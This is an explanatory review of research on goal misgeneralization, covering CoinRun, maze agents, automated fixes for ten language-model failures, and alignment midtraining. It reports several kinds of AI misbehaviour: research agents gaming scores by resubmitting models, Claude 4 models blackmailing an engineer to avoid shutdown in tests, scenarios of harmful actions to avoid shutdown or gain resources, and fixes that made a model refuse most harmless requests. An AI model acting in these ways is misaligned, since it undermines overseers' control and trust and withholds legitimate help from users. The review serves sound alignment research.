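DivDis performed well even when the training data had no examples that robustness algorithms could use to separate the intended feature from the spurious one. Lee and colleagues altered the Waterbirds dataset so that the background always matched the type of bird in training. DivDis scored 82.4% on the hardest combination of bird and background, while two heads trained without the diversity penalty scored 36.0%, even with the same procedure for choosing between them. In another test, each picture combined a handwritten digit with a vehicle, and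 in training each digit always appeared with the same type of vehicle. Standard training and group DRO did no better than guessing, while DivDis scored over 75%. Lee and colleagues argue that methods that learn only one function cannot resolve this kind of ambiguity.

But DivDis depends heavily on its unlabelled data. In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) varied how often the digit and the vehicle went together in the unlabelled pictures. DivDis worked best when the two were unrelated, while D-BAT, a similar method that only rewards disagreement, worked best when the training pairing was reversed. Each method lost up to 30 percentage points of accuracy when the mix was not ideal for it. Both fell to chance as the pairing in the unlabelled pictures approached the one in training, because the heads then had no examples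 to disagree on.

Inductive bias also mattered. Using the second-best combination of network and pretraining method instead of the best lowered scores by up to 20 points on standard datasets. Benoit and colleagues could choose the unlabelled data so that one type of network generalized well while another performed no better than chance, or the reverse. Training more than two heads brought no meaningful improvement.

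### The CoinRun agent that asked one question

The company Aligned AI applied diversification to CoinRun. In *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) describe an agent based on ACE, the company's "Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation". They cite the DomainBed comparison and accept that generalization methods have hardly beaten the baseline on images, but consider ACE a strong candidate to do better.

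The agent first trained on levels with the coin at the right-hand end. It then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, without reward, and recorded images from the first 50 time steps of each. ACE compared these images with rewarded and unrewarded moments from training and produced two candidate reward functions. One rewarded the agent for reaching the right-hand end, and the other for getting the coin.

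The researchers tried two ways of using these candidate rewards. In the first, a "prudent" agent pursued the average of the two. In the second, a person could look at two images, each showing what one candidate counted as success, and pick the right one. The agent then trained for 100,000 more steps in the new kind of level, with the chosen candidate as its reward. The researchers tested the agents on 50,000 levels.

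| Agent | Extra information about the new levels | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Moves right, jumping at random | None | 55.50% |
| Standard training | None | 59.13% |
| ACE, pursuing both candidate rewards | Unlabelled images from 50 levels | 65.42% |
| ACE, pursuing the candidate a person chose | The same images and one human choice | 71.70% |

The first row shows how often an agent bumps into the coin just by heading right. Standard training added less than four points to that rate, probably because the agent had learned to avoid monsters and lava. Without the human choice, ACE scored 6.3 points higher than standard training, and the choice added another 6.3. In at least one level, the ACE agent turned back for the coin, while the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall.

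This is direct evidence against the view that no algorithm can help with a wrong goal, but ACE would not have been eligible for DomainBed because it used images from the test levels. ACE could learn from the 50 levels that the coin is not always at the end of the level, and from the human choice which of the two the designers cared about. Benoit and colleagues' results suggest that ACE would have had no way to distinguish the two goals if the coin had also been at the end of all 50 levels.

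"Solving" is also too strong a word for an agent that still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. The paper doesn't report how well an agent could do after training with the true reward on levels like these, so it's hard to know how much better the result could have been. It also doesn't include an agent that practised for 100,000 steps in the new levels while pursuing the wrong candidate, which would have shown how much of the gain came from practice. With 50,000 test levels, chance in the testing can't explain the differences, but the paper doesn't report how much the results vary between training runs.

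ACE is proprietary, and the paper describes its inputs and outputs but not how it works, so outside researchers can't reproduce the result from the paper alone. Aligned AI also has an interest in a favourable result. The result is more believable, though, because DivDis, a similar published method, succeeded on comparable problems with images.

### Feedback from a language model

A language model can replace some human judgment of an agent's behaviour. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, tried this in the maze game with cheese in or near the top right corner. They trained the agent for 50 million steps, then showed OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo 300 of the agent's runs and asked how its behaviour might fail to generalize. In 80% of queries, the model's response pointed out that the agent could be confusing the cheese with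 where the cheese was placed.

The researchers wanted a method for developers who can't change the training environment or can't get a reward in the new one, so they didn't take the obvious step of training the agent in mazes with the cheese elsewhere. They only observed it in mazes with randomly placed cheese, and had GPT-4 judge which run was better in each of about 1,800 pairs. They then trained a reward model to predict those judgments, and used it as the reward while training the agent for another 25 million steps in the original mazes.

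They repeated this for ten sizes of the region in which the cheese could appear during training. The new reward improved the agent's performance in seven cases and made no difference in three. It didn't help when the cheese was always in the corner, even though the reward model had learned from mazes with the cheese elsewhere. The agent still trained in the original mazes, where going to the corner always meant going to the cheese, so it never received less reward for pursuing the wrong goal. The benefit was greatest for a region of size 4 and shrank for larger regions as the ordinary agent began to learn the right goal.

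The researchers supplied the intended goal by telling GPT-4 in the prompt that the mouse was supposed to get to the cheese. GPT-4 then applied that instruction to many runs. In 77% of runs, it correctly judged whether the mouse had reached the cheese, compared with about 50% for guessing. It could solve only 10% of the mazes itself. Newer models would probably do better at both tasks, but someone would still need to tell them the goal.

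### Asking an expert for help

Developers might also leave the wrong goal in place and have the agent ask for help in unfamiliar situations. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this in CoinRun. The help came from a second agent trained on levels with the coin in random places, so it had the information that the first agent lacked.

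The researchers first had the agent ask an expert for help whenever it was unusually uncertain about its next action. This helped even when the agent asked very rarely, but it usually asked only after reaching the right-hand wall, and hardly ever when it passed the coin. Using an automatic detector of unfamiliar images to decide when to ask worked somewhat better, particularly when the detector used the agent's internal representation of the screen. Asking at random moments worked about as well as the detector and clearly better than asking when uncertain. The researchers suspect that random requests brought in the expert earlier in the level, before the agent had made a mistake.

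To find out how much better the timing of help requests could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two systems on the test levels themselves to decide when to ask. Both did far better than every other method. The one given the screen asked for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The one given only the original agent's internal representation asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent. It had learned to ask near ledges, where the expert's jumps often led to a coin. The researchers conclude that the original agent may not represent the coin at all. If so, no method that relies on the agent's internal state could reliably detect that the coin had moved.

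*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) offers some theory about when asking a mentor for help can work. It studies agents that need their mentor less and less over time, but it assumes that what the mentor would do in one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. Two CoinRun screens can be almost identical except for the position of the coin and still call for different moves, so whether this assumption holds in CoinRun depends on how similarity is defined.

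Some of the same researchers have since built a benchmark for this problem. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) tests agents in a range of environments on when to hand over control to an expert they could not interact with in training. Some evidence suggests that language-model agents can also learn when to ask questions. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) reports that rewarding a model for asking useful questions on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa. But developers can give that reward only on training tasks where they already know what information is missing.

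## Does changing the data do more than changing the training method?

Changing the data is the more dependable fix when the training data contain no situations that distinguish the intended goal from other goals, such as CoinRun levels with the coin away from the end, because a new training method can then rely only on its own bias. Once the data include such situations, the training method can make a large difference to how much a system learns from them. In the one language-model experiment that restricted the data and the objective in turn, the objective mattered more.

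### Moving the coin in 2% of levels

Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents, varying how often the coin was in a random place. They tested each agent in levels where the coin was always in a random place, and counted how often it missed the coin and went on to the end of the level. They also counted how often each agent died or got stuck in its training levels, to distinguish a lack of skill from pursuit of the wrong goal.

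Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels (about 2,000 in a standard training set of 100,000) made the agents much better at pursuing the coin, and higher shares helped further. The reward and the training algorithm stayed the same.

For comparison, the researchers measured how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would hit it by accident. Even agents that had never trained with a moved coin hit it more often than this, so the coin may have influenced them slightly.

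The 2% figure isn't a general threshold. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* points out that Langosco and colleagues tested no share between zero and 2%, so moving fewer coins might have been enough. In two of that paper's three maze games, ordinary training needed about 10%.

Varying the position of the reward also worked less well in Langosco and colleagues' cheese maze than in CoinRun. Agents kept relying on location until the cheese could appear in a fairly large region. This is probably because heading for the corner worked almost as well as heading for the cheese in many of the new mazes. If the cheese is two squares from the corner, an agent that heads for the corner needs only a short detour to reach it, whereas a CoinRun agent that runs past the coin usually loses the whole reward.

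### Why more of the same data doesn't help

Suppose that a share *α* of the training levels are distinguishing, and that following the proxy goal costs an agent *C* points in each of them. Then

$$\text{average reward lost by following the proxy} = \alpha C$$

The total number of levels doesn't appear in this formula. A coin in CoinRun is worth 10 points, so for an agent that misses every moved coin and collects all the others, the averages are:

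| Training levels | Levels with a moved coin | Average points lost per level |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 10,000,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 100,000 | 2,000 | 0.2 |
| 10,000,000 | 2,000 | 0.002 |

Adding 9.9 million ordinary levels does not correct the goal of an agent that has never seen a moved coin. If the data already include 2,000 levels with moved coins, the extra levels dilute them, so an agent with the wrong goal loses less reward on average. In ordinary training, then, the share of levels that distinguish the right goal from the wrong one matters as well as their number. An automatic search for high-regret levels can reduce the dilution by replaying these rare levels.

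More varied obstacles don't help either. Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralization requires this kind of variety, because an agent trained without it tends to memorize action sequences and fail in a new level.

### Ten failures in language models

A much larger experiment, from August 2026, tested combinations of data and training objectives on language models. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner used AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to look for fixes to ten known failures in small open models of about 2 to 7 billion parameters.

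Five agents worked on each failure in parallel. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training objective and training set, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and checked its score before trying again. The agents could not train on benchmark questions or on text from a larger model. They proposed 1,601 methods in all.

Three to five benchmarks determined each score. On each benchmark, the researchers calculated

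$$\text{share of the gap closed} = \frac{\text{score after training} - \text{score before}}{1 - \text{score before}}$$

A model that improves from 0.50 to 0.80 has closed 60% of the gap to a perfect score. The overall score is the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each benchmark, which heavily penalizes uneven progress. A method that closes 81% of the gap on one benchmark and 1% on another scores 9%, while the ordinary average is 41%.

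Only some of the ten failures resemble goal misgeneralization. They were chosen because they were widely studied and plausible in a released model. The study did not establish their causes, so it is unclear whether the original training reward was correct in each case, as the definition of goal misgeneralization requires. The last column of the table is a judgement about the most likely cause, and the percentages are the best scores Chen and colleagues report.

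| Failure | Gap closed | Resemblance to goal misgeneralization |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection: obeying instructions hidden in a document | 79% | Fairly close. In most conversations, "obey any instruction" and "obey the user" call for the same behaviour. |
| Jailbreaks: helping with a disguised harmful request | 67% | Fairly close. "Refuse what looks harmful" works until someone disguises a request. |
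| Deception: saying something the model knows is false, under pressure | 82% | Partial. The model has the knowledge but doesn't use it as intended. |
| Power seeking: taking harmful actions for needless advantage | 41% | Partial. The model may be competent, but its training may never have discouraged this. |
| Sycophancy: giving in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% | Doubtful. Human raters may have rewarded agreement, which would make the reward wrong. |
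| Reward hacking: exploiting a stand-in for what the user wants | 96% | Doubtful, for the same reason. |
| Social bias: treating demographic groups differently | 60% | Closer to a classifier that relies on a spurious feature. |
| Privacy violation: revealing personal information | 57% | Weak. The model may not have learned when sharing is acceptable. |
| Hallucination: making claims a source doesn't support | 40% | Weak. This is mostly a failure of accuracy. |
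| Concealing uncertainty: answering too confidently | 39% | Weak, since this is mostly poor calibration. |

The improvements carried over to some new situations. For every failure, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The researchers also used Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour from another and a judge rates the result. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every failure and conversation length. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

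### What one benchmark leaves undecided

These results depended on using several benchmarks. When a team of agents optimized for a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark and 69.4% on a second. But it closed only 2.0% of the gap on another benchmark from the same set, and it made the model worse by 11.9% on yet another.

A larger test on jailbreaks was more discouraging. Each of three eight-agent teams optimized for one benchmark and made progress on it. But when the researchers tested each team's winner on three measures it had not been optimized for, the average change was close to zero.

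The jailbreak test also shows how a benchmark can fail to distinguish the intended goal from other goals. If the test contains only harmful requests, a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. Chen and colleagues therefore included harmless requests and rejected any method that made the model refuse too many of them. On the HarmBench benchmark, the rejected methods closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for the accepted ones. In the worst case, the model answered only 6% of the harmless requests.

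The harmless requests serve the same purpose as the moved coins, because a model that learned "refuse requests" would respond to harmless requests differently from one that learned "refuse harmful requests". Somebody had to include both the requests and the coins, but the coins affected training directly, while the requests affected which methods the researchers accepted.

Several of the agents' training sets had this structure too. The best method for reducing deception taught a model to stick to the truth when a prompt contained a false statement. Training only on false statements might have taught the model to contradict every prompt, so the agent added matching prompts that differed only in that the statement was true, to which the model should respond normally. More than half of the 1,601 methods used matched examples of some kind, but the study didn't test how much of the improvement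 came from them.

### Restricting the objective and the data

Chen and colleagues tried to separate the effects of data and objective in one case, sycophancy in a 2-billion-parameter model. They repeated the search three times with different restrictions and compared the results with the unrestricted run. Every run produced at least 150 methods.

In two of the restricted runs, the agents could use only supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers. One run required them to use public datasets unchanged, while the other let them write templates and have the model generate its own examples. The third run also allowed templates and self-generated examples, and it added one term to the objective, a penalty for diverging from a frozen copy of the original model.

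One way to use this penalty is to give the frozen copy a plain question and give the model in training the same question with a user's mistaken opinion attached. The model learns to match the copy's next-word probabilities, so the opinion has less influence on its answer.

The table gives the share of the gap closed by the best method in each run. The overall score also includes a third test.

| What the agents could use | Overall score | Test of feedback to users | Test of social sycophancy |
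|---|---|---|---|
| Public data, supervised fine-tuning only | 6.0% | 41.0% | 1.5% |
| Free choice of data, supervised fine-tuning only | 4.5% | 37.0% | 1.1% |
| Free choice of data, with the added penalty | 18.7% | 61.9% | 12.9% |
| Free choice of data and objective | 26.4% | 67.7% | 33.3% |

Freedom to change the data made no clear difference, but adding the penalty roughly quadrupled the overall score. The unrestricted run did even better, mainly because it also altered the model's internal activations to make the frozen copy less sycophantic.

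This is good evidence that an objective can matter even when it adds no information about the intended goal. The agents in every run knew what sycophancy was and received benchmark scores. When they could choose the data freely, they could also train the model to repeat its answer to the plain question, which expresses the idea that a user's opinion shouldn't change the answer. The penalty seems to have made better use of the same idea, perhaps because the frozen copy supplies a probability for every possible next word, while an example answer supplies only one word at a time. The penalty can also protect the model's other abilities, which would have helped because the researchers disqualified methods that clearly damaged them.

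But the geometric mean makes the gap look larger than it was on some tests. The unrestricted method's overall score was almost six times that of supervised fine-tuning with free data, while its score on the feedback test was less than twice as high. The comparison, which Chen and colleagues call a case study, included only one run of each kind, on one failure and one small model. They didn't test these methods on the unseen benchmark or with Petri, so the comparison doesn't show which change generalizes better.

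It also doesn't show what would happen if the training data contained no distinguishing situations. All the agents could look for examples of users with mistaken opinions, so their position was more like that of a developer who already has some levels where the coin has been moved.

### What better data can do with ordinary training

Ordinary supervised fine-tuning was enough for large improvements on other failures. It was used in the deception method that trained on matched true and false statements, and deception had the second-highest score of the failures. So the sycophancy result doesn't mean that fixing a language model generally requires a new objective.

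In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) had already used ordinary fine-tuning to reduce sycophancy. Their automated system starts with one example of a failure and proposes hypotheses about what kinds of question trigger it. Each new hypothesis changes an earlier one in at most two ways. For each hypothesis, the system writes 20 questions that should trigger the failure and 20 harmless counterparts, then uses the results to decide what to try next. Ten rounds with five or six hypotheses each would give about 2,000 to 2,400 questions.

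Most of the sycophancy questions were conversations in which a user rejected a correct answer. In the harmless counterparts, the user rejected a wrong one. A model that never changed its answer would do well on the first kind and fail the second.

After training on this data, a 7-billion-parameter model's sycophancy rate on an outside benchmark fell from 68% to 42%. Training on an older sycophancy dataset with the same settings made the model more sycophantic. Those settings were the best for the new data, which may have put the older dataset at a disadvantage. Still, both datasets were about the same failure, so the difference suggests that the choice of examples matters a great deal.

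This result conflicts less with the 4.5% in the table than it may seem to. A fall from 68% to 42% closes about 38% of the gap, and supervised fine-tuning closed 37% and 41% of the gap on the feedback test, which comes from the same collection. The two studies used different models and rules, so the match may be partly a coincidence.

The size of the training set mattered much less. Chen and colleagues could determine the size for 1,449 of their 1,601 methods, and for seven of the ten failures they found almost no correlation between size and score. Power seeking was the clearest exception. The highest-scoring tenth of its methods used an average of 530 examples, compared with 286 for the lowest-scoring tenth. The methods also differed in other ways, so this doesn't show what adding data to a fixed method would do. But it fits what we would expect from CoinRun, where another million ordinary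 levels would not have helped.

In a separate run, the researchers allowed changes only to the data. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had received some initial alignment training but not most of what Anthropic normally does. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 training sets in about 60 hours. The best one had only about 2,400 examples, from simple templates and public datasets. Training on it closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on a Petri audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

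A small, well-chosen dataset can evidently help a lot, even with a large model. But Claude Sonnet 5 was optimizing for the audit that provided the final score, which probably makes its result look too good next to the released model's. The audit covers ten failures, while the released model's training had to cover many more. We also can't tell from this run whether the data or the objective matters more for such a model, because no comparable run could change the objective.

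### How reliable are these improvements?

The best of about 150 methods will usually look better than it is, because some methods score well by luck. The agents tried to exploit this. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods as cheating, and 26 of those involved resubmitting the same model in the hope of a higher score.

The Petri audits are a better guide, since the researchers didn't use them to choose among methods in the main experiments. In two cases, they audited methods from different parts of the ranking. For deception, the untrained model scored 7.5 on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. A mid-ranked method reduced this to 5.4, and the top-ranked method reduced it to 5.7. For prompt injection, a mid-ranked method reduced the score from 8.7 to 2.5, and the top-ranked method reduced it to 2.1. So the improvements over the untrained models seem to be real, but much of the difference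 between the mid-ranked and top-ranked methods disappeared in the audits.

After the fixes, scores on IFEval, a test of how well a model follows precise instructions, fell for all ten failures, and for five of them the drop was between 9.5 and 12 points. The researchers meant to reject methods that damaged the model's abilities, but their check used only 200 questions and could miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points. Any one of these drops could be due to chance, but it is unlikely that all ten were. This is a serious side effect for an agent that is supposed to follow its user's instructions.

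Zhang and colleagues had a similar problem when they moved to a different model. With settings that had worked on the first model, the new model's accuracy on a test of general knowledge and reasoning fell from 46% to 12%. To prevent this, the system devoted 85% of its training budget to ordinary data. That left little for the fix, and the failure rate fell by only slightly more than two percentage points.

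It isn't known how long the improvements last. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the new behaviour survives extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is how developers often train agents. If that later training rewarded the old behaviour, or included no situations where the two differed, the model might gradually revert.

### Somebody has to find the situations

Langosco and colleagues knew to move the coin because they had fixed its position to produce the failure. A developer who hadn't noticed that the coin was always at the end would have had no reason to move it.

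Developers don't need to think of every situation individually. Zhang and colleagues set aside their most unusual hypotheses for testing, and the improvements carried over to them. In the larger study, the improvements carried over to unseen benchmarks for all ten failures. But the people who chose these tests already knew what kind of failure they were looking for.

After finding such a situation, developers also need a way to train the agent in it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* suggests that simulators, or AI models that generate environments, could provide a very wide range of situations. This is more plausible for a maze than for a task that takes an agent several days in a real company, where even a human supervisor may not know which outcome to reward.

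Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their automated researchers have nothing to optimize when a failure has no benchmark, either because it is new or because it is too mild in today's models for anyone to have measured it. As possible remedies, they suggest training a model to predict the next generation's failures from those of earlier ones, and building tests automatically from a few examples of a newly discovered failure. Training on documents that describe the intended behaviour before fine-tuning might also reduce the need to list situations in advance.

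The hardest case is a proxy goal that nobody suspects. The situations that would reveal it are likely to be missing from the tests as well as the training data, so the system could score well on both.

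## Can pretraining make the intended goal the one that is learned?

Pretraining can lead a model to learn the intended goal when its later training examples fit two goals equally well. In the most thorough public test so far, however, a few contradictory examples reversed this effect, and the model did not reliably follow rules it had only read about. Unlike a robustness algorithm, pretraining adds information, so its effect depends heavily on how far the model generalizes from that information. Image classifiers provide some initial evidence about how far models do this.

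### What pretraining does for image classifiers

Many recent robustness algorithms start from CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions on hundreds of millions of examples from the web. When a DomainBed test holds back sketches from training, such a network may already have seen many sketches during pretraining. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2024) examines how much of the algorithms' recent progress comes from this earlier exposure.

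CLIP turns a picture into a list of numbers, *u*, and a piece of text into another list, *v*. Before any further training, the researchers measured how well each test picture matched its correct label, written as "A photo of a dog" or similar:

$$\text{match score} = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

A high score means the pretrained network already connects the picture with the right word. They left out pictures that scored below 0.15, many of which had wrong labels, and the few above 0.4, which often contained the label as printed text. They split the rest at 0.21, where accuracy starts to climb, and admit that this threshold is somewhat subjective.

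They then trained each algorithm on five DomainBed datasets in the usual way and tested it separately on the two groups of pictures. The table gives the average accuracy in percent.

| Method | Well-matched pictures | Poorly matched pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained network, no further training | 79.0 | 48.1 |
| Standard training | 71.1 | 47.0 |
| CORAL | 70.6 | 45.8 |
| MIRO with weight averaging | 84.1 | 57.2 |
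| CLIPood | 84.7 | 57.1 |
| Training that includes the test domain | 91.0 | 75.8 |

Like MIRO, CLIPood keeps the network close to its pretrained state. That seems to matter a lot, because standard training did worse on the well-matched pictures than the pretrained network had done with no further training at all. (The comparison left out ERM++, the better-tuned version of standard training, so it may exaggerate the advantage of the newer methods.)

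Every method did much worse on the poorly matched pictures. Some of these are harder, since they often show a small object in a busy scene, and even a network trained on the test domain lost 15 points. But CLIPood lost almost 28 points, and it trailed that network by 6.3 points on the well-matched pictures and 18.7 on the poorly matched ones.

Much of the shortfall comes from Terra Incognita, the wildlife dataset. Without it, the two gaps shrink to 0.4 and 7.6 points. On the dataset's poorly matched pictures, CLIPood scored 19.9%, while a network trained on labelled pictures from the same location scored 83.2%. A network could therefore learn to classify these pictures, but neither pretraining nor the algorithm had given CLIPood's network what it needed to do so.

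Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods exploit pretrained features and largely fail to learn new general ones. That is slightly too harsh, because CLIPood gained nine points over the pretrained network even on the poorly matched pictures. Still, the results suggest that pretraining helps because a domain missing from a benchmark's training data may be present in the pretraining data, in which case the test isn't really out-of-distribution. Clip art, for example, fell mostly into the well-matched group, probably because it is common on the web.

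The match score doesn't prove this account, because it measures how well the network learned to connect a picture with its label, whatever the reason. The similarity between each test picture and its closest pretraining picture predicted accuracy less well than the match score did. Apparently, including a similar picture in pretraining isn't enough if the network didn't learn what the picture shows.

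If goals work the same way, pretraining should help most when it teaches a model about the intended goal in situations like those it will meet later. Developers can try to arrange this.

### Why documents might settle an underdetermined goal

In midtraining, developers continue training a pretrained language model on documents that describe how an AI system behaves and why. These might be manuals, news articles or stories, and another language model usually writes them. The developers then train the model on conversations so that it learns to act as an assistant.

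Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) call their version Model Spec Midtraining, after the specification in which a developer sets out how its model should behave. One of their experiments, later repeated in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), first trained some models on documents that connected a liking for cream cheese with affordability, and others on documents that connected it with America. Both groups then trained on conversations in which the assistant favoured cream cheese. These conversations fit either value, but the hope is that the first group will favour affordable things in general and the second will favour American ones.

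We can express this hope in terms of odds. For a learner that weighed the evidence perfectly,

$$\frac{P(\text{intended} \mid \text{data})}{P(\text{proxy} \mid \text{data})} = \frac{P(\text{intended})}{P(\text{proxy})} \times \frac{P(\text{data} \mid \text{intended})}{P(\text{data} \mid \text{proxy})}$$

The last fraction compares how well the two goals explain the training examples. If every example fits both goals equally well, the fraction is 1, and the examples leave the odds unchanged no matter how many there are. If documents had already moved the odds from 1:1 to 9:1, the odds would stay at 9:1, and the outcome would depend on those documents. A neural network doesn't calculate these odds, but researchers mean roughly this when they say midtraining changes a model's prior.

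Midtraining therefore adds information about the intended goal, which a new training objective doesn't do by itself. It also requires less of developers than moving the coin does, because they have to be able to describe the goal they want but don't have to guess which proxy goal the model might learn instead.

### Evidence that it works

Some of the favourable evidence comes from *Alignment Pretraining*, in which Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. One learned from ordinary web text, and another from web text with most of the material about AI removed. Two more learned from ordinary text plus about 1% of added documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved well in one model's added documents and badly in the other's. The researchers then gave the models thousands of scenarios with two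 possible actions, one of them harmful. The harmful action always served a purpose an AI system might have, such as avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources.

The model trained on ordinary text chose the harmful action 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the model that had read about well-behaved AI. Removing the material about AI reduced the rate only to 31%. The researchers had generated thousands of documents for each of these scenarios, so the test was close to the training data. But the documents about well-behaved AI also reduced the rate from 40% to 6% on scenarios for which the researchers had generated none.

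All the models then went through the same training as assistants, including safety training. Afterwards, with a prompt that encouraged good behaviour, the model trained on ordinary text chose the harmful action 34% of the time, while the model whose original training included documents about well-behaved AI still chose it 9% of the time. Adding these documents only in the last tenth of the original training gave most of the benefit, so developers may not have to start from scratch. The main limitation is that the models only had to pick one of two written answers, which is much easier than behaving well throughout a long task.

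*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic trained its own models on documents. In fictional scenarios, Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers considered whether some part of the training had accidentally encouraged this, but they came to believe the main cause was that nearly all of the safety training consisted of ordinary conversations, with no examples of the model using tools to act on its own. When acting on its own, the model seemed to fall back on what pretraining had taught it about AI characters, many of them from science fiction. One sign of this was that it behaved worse when the AI in the scenario wasn't called Claude. If the diagnosis is right, the failure was fairly close to goal misgeneralization, because the safety training rewarded the right behaviour but covered too few situations.

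Anthropic trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out the values and character the company wants Claude to have, and on stories about AI systems that live up to it. Its blackmail rate in tests fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail or anything like the test scenarios. The improvement lasted through reinforcement learning on tasks that rewarded harmless behaviour.

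Another of their experiments suggests that giving reasons helps. The researchers fine-tuned a model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant passed up a chance to do something unethical. Misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%, even though the scenarios closely resembled the test. When the assistant in the transcripts also discussed its values, the rate fell to about 3%. This may be because an assistant that ignores a chance to do wrong could have many different goals, including just completing its task, and the stated reasons rule some of them out.

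This is a company's account of its own models, and the tests covered only a few kinds of scenario. Kutasov and colleagues also say their methods can't replace good reinforcement learning, and they don't claim the methods would stop a model from learning to cheat on tasks that reward cheating.

Li and colleagues tested whether Model Spec Midtraining reduced how often AI agents took harmful actions in scenarios similar to Anthropic's. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on good behaviour reduced the rate from 68% to 48%, and adding midtraining reduced it to 5%. For the newer Qwen3-32B, fine-tuning alone reduced the rate from 54% to 14%, which left less room for improvement, and adding midtraining reduced it to 7%. Baines and colleagues, an outside group, tested the released models and measured 3% and 11% for the midtrained versions, close to the original figures.

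They had less success with cream cheese. Documents about affordability might make a model value affordability directly, whatever it learns afterwards. To show that the documents changed what the model learned from the conversations, the two together have to do more than the sum of their separate effects. If *T* is the model's score for the value in question, this means

$$T(\text{both}) - T(\text{conversations only}) - T(\text{documents only}) + T(\text{neither}) > 0$$

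Suppose a model scores 0.30 with neither the documents nor the conversations, 0.35 with only the conversations, 0.40 with only the documents and 0.60 with both. The separate gains sum to 0.15, but the combined gain is 0.30, so the interaction is 0.15. The researchers calculated this interaction in six models for two values, affordability and America. Six of the twelve results were clearly positive, one was marginal, and five were indistinguishable from zero. The model with the strongest interaction for each value showed none for the other. In several models, the documents had an effect with or without the conversations. That can be useful to a developer, but it is weak evidence that midtraining controls how a model interprets ambiguous examples.

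### A dispatcher with two possible goals

The main experiment by Baines and colleagues is a closer test of an underdetermined goal. In an invented trading world, an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trade runs. It could follow a charter, a list of fairness rules that never mentions money. Under the charter, a crew qualifies for a run if it is skilled enough, has done fewer than three runs that week and has any specialty the run requires. The run goes to the qualified crew with the fewest runs that year, with further rules to break ties. The dispatcher could instead ignore the charter and choose the cheapest crew, a goal the researchers call Coin.

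In one of their examples, a run has a difficulty of 4 and needs three sailors for five days. Only one of the five crews, Kest, has a skill level of at least 4, so Kest is the correct choice under the charter. Kest is also the cheapest crew, at 405 coins compared with 510 for the next cheapest, so a dispatcher that cared only about money would choose it too. The example fits both goals, as an original CoinRun level does.

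The researchers midtrained one copy of a model on documents about dispatchers that follow the charter, another on documents about dispatchers that maximize profit, and a control copy on unrelated text. They did not design the charter documents to bring up the profit rule and reject it. They then taught each copy to follow general instructions and trained it on 8,192 example assignments. They tested the copies on cases where the two goals require different crews.

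When all the examples were ambiguous, the documents largely determined the outcome. With GLM-4.5-Air, a model of about 110 billion parameters, the copy trained on documents about the charter followed it 90% of the time, compared with 37% for the control copy. The copy trained on documents about profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with cases in which the goals conflict and the assistant chooses the cheapest crew. This cut charter-following from 90% to 13%. Increasing the midtraining from 190 million tokens to a billion raised that figure only to 17%. The copy midtrained on text about profit changed less when 2% of its examples favoured the charter, but the rate at which it chose the cheapest crew still fell from 92% to 46%.

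The odds formula shows how so few examples could have such a large effect. Suppose the documents set the odds at 9:1 in favour of the charter. Suppose also that, in a conflicting case, a dispatcher that follows the charter would choose the cheapest crew by mistake one time in ten, and a profit-maximizing one would choose it nine times in ten. The 8,028 ambiguous examples leave the odds unchanged. The first conflicting example brings them to 1:1 and the second to 1:9. A perfect reasoner would reject the charter well before the last of the 164 conflicting examples, because they are evidence that the trainers want the cheapest crew.

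In goal misgeneralization the training reward is correct, so any examples that distinguish the intended goal from another should favour the intended one. The 90% figure is therefore more relevant to goal misgeneralization on its own. The 13% figure shows what can happen if a few examples are also wrong. Developers of large models have to expect such errors. Anthropic, for instance, suspected that faulty tasks had rewarded some of its models for cheating.

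The researchers also tried replacing 2% of the ambiguous examples with ones that favoured the charter. The table gives the percentage of test cases in which each model followed the charter.

| Charter documents | Distinguishing examples (2%) | GLM-4.5-Air | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 37 | 43 | 22 |
| Yes | None | 90 | 75 | 65 |
| No | Favour the charter | 77 | 85 | 65 |
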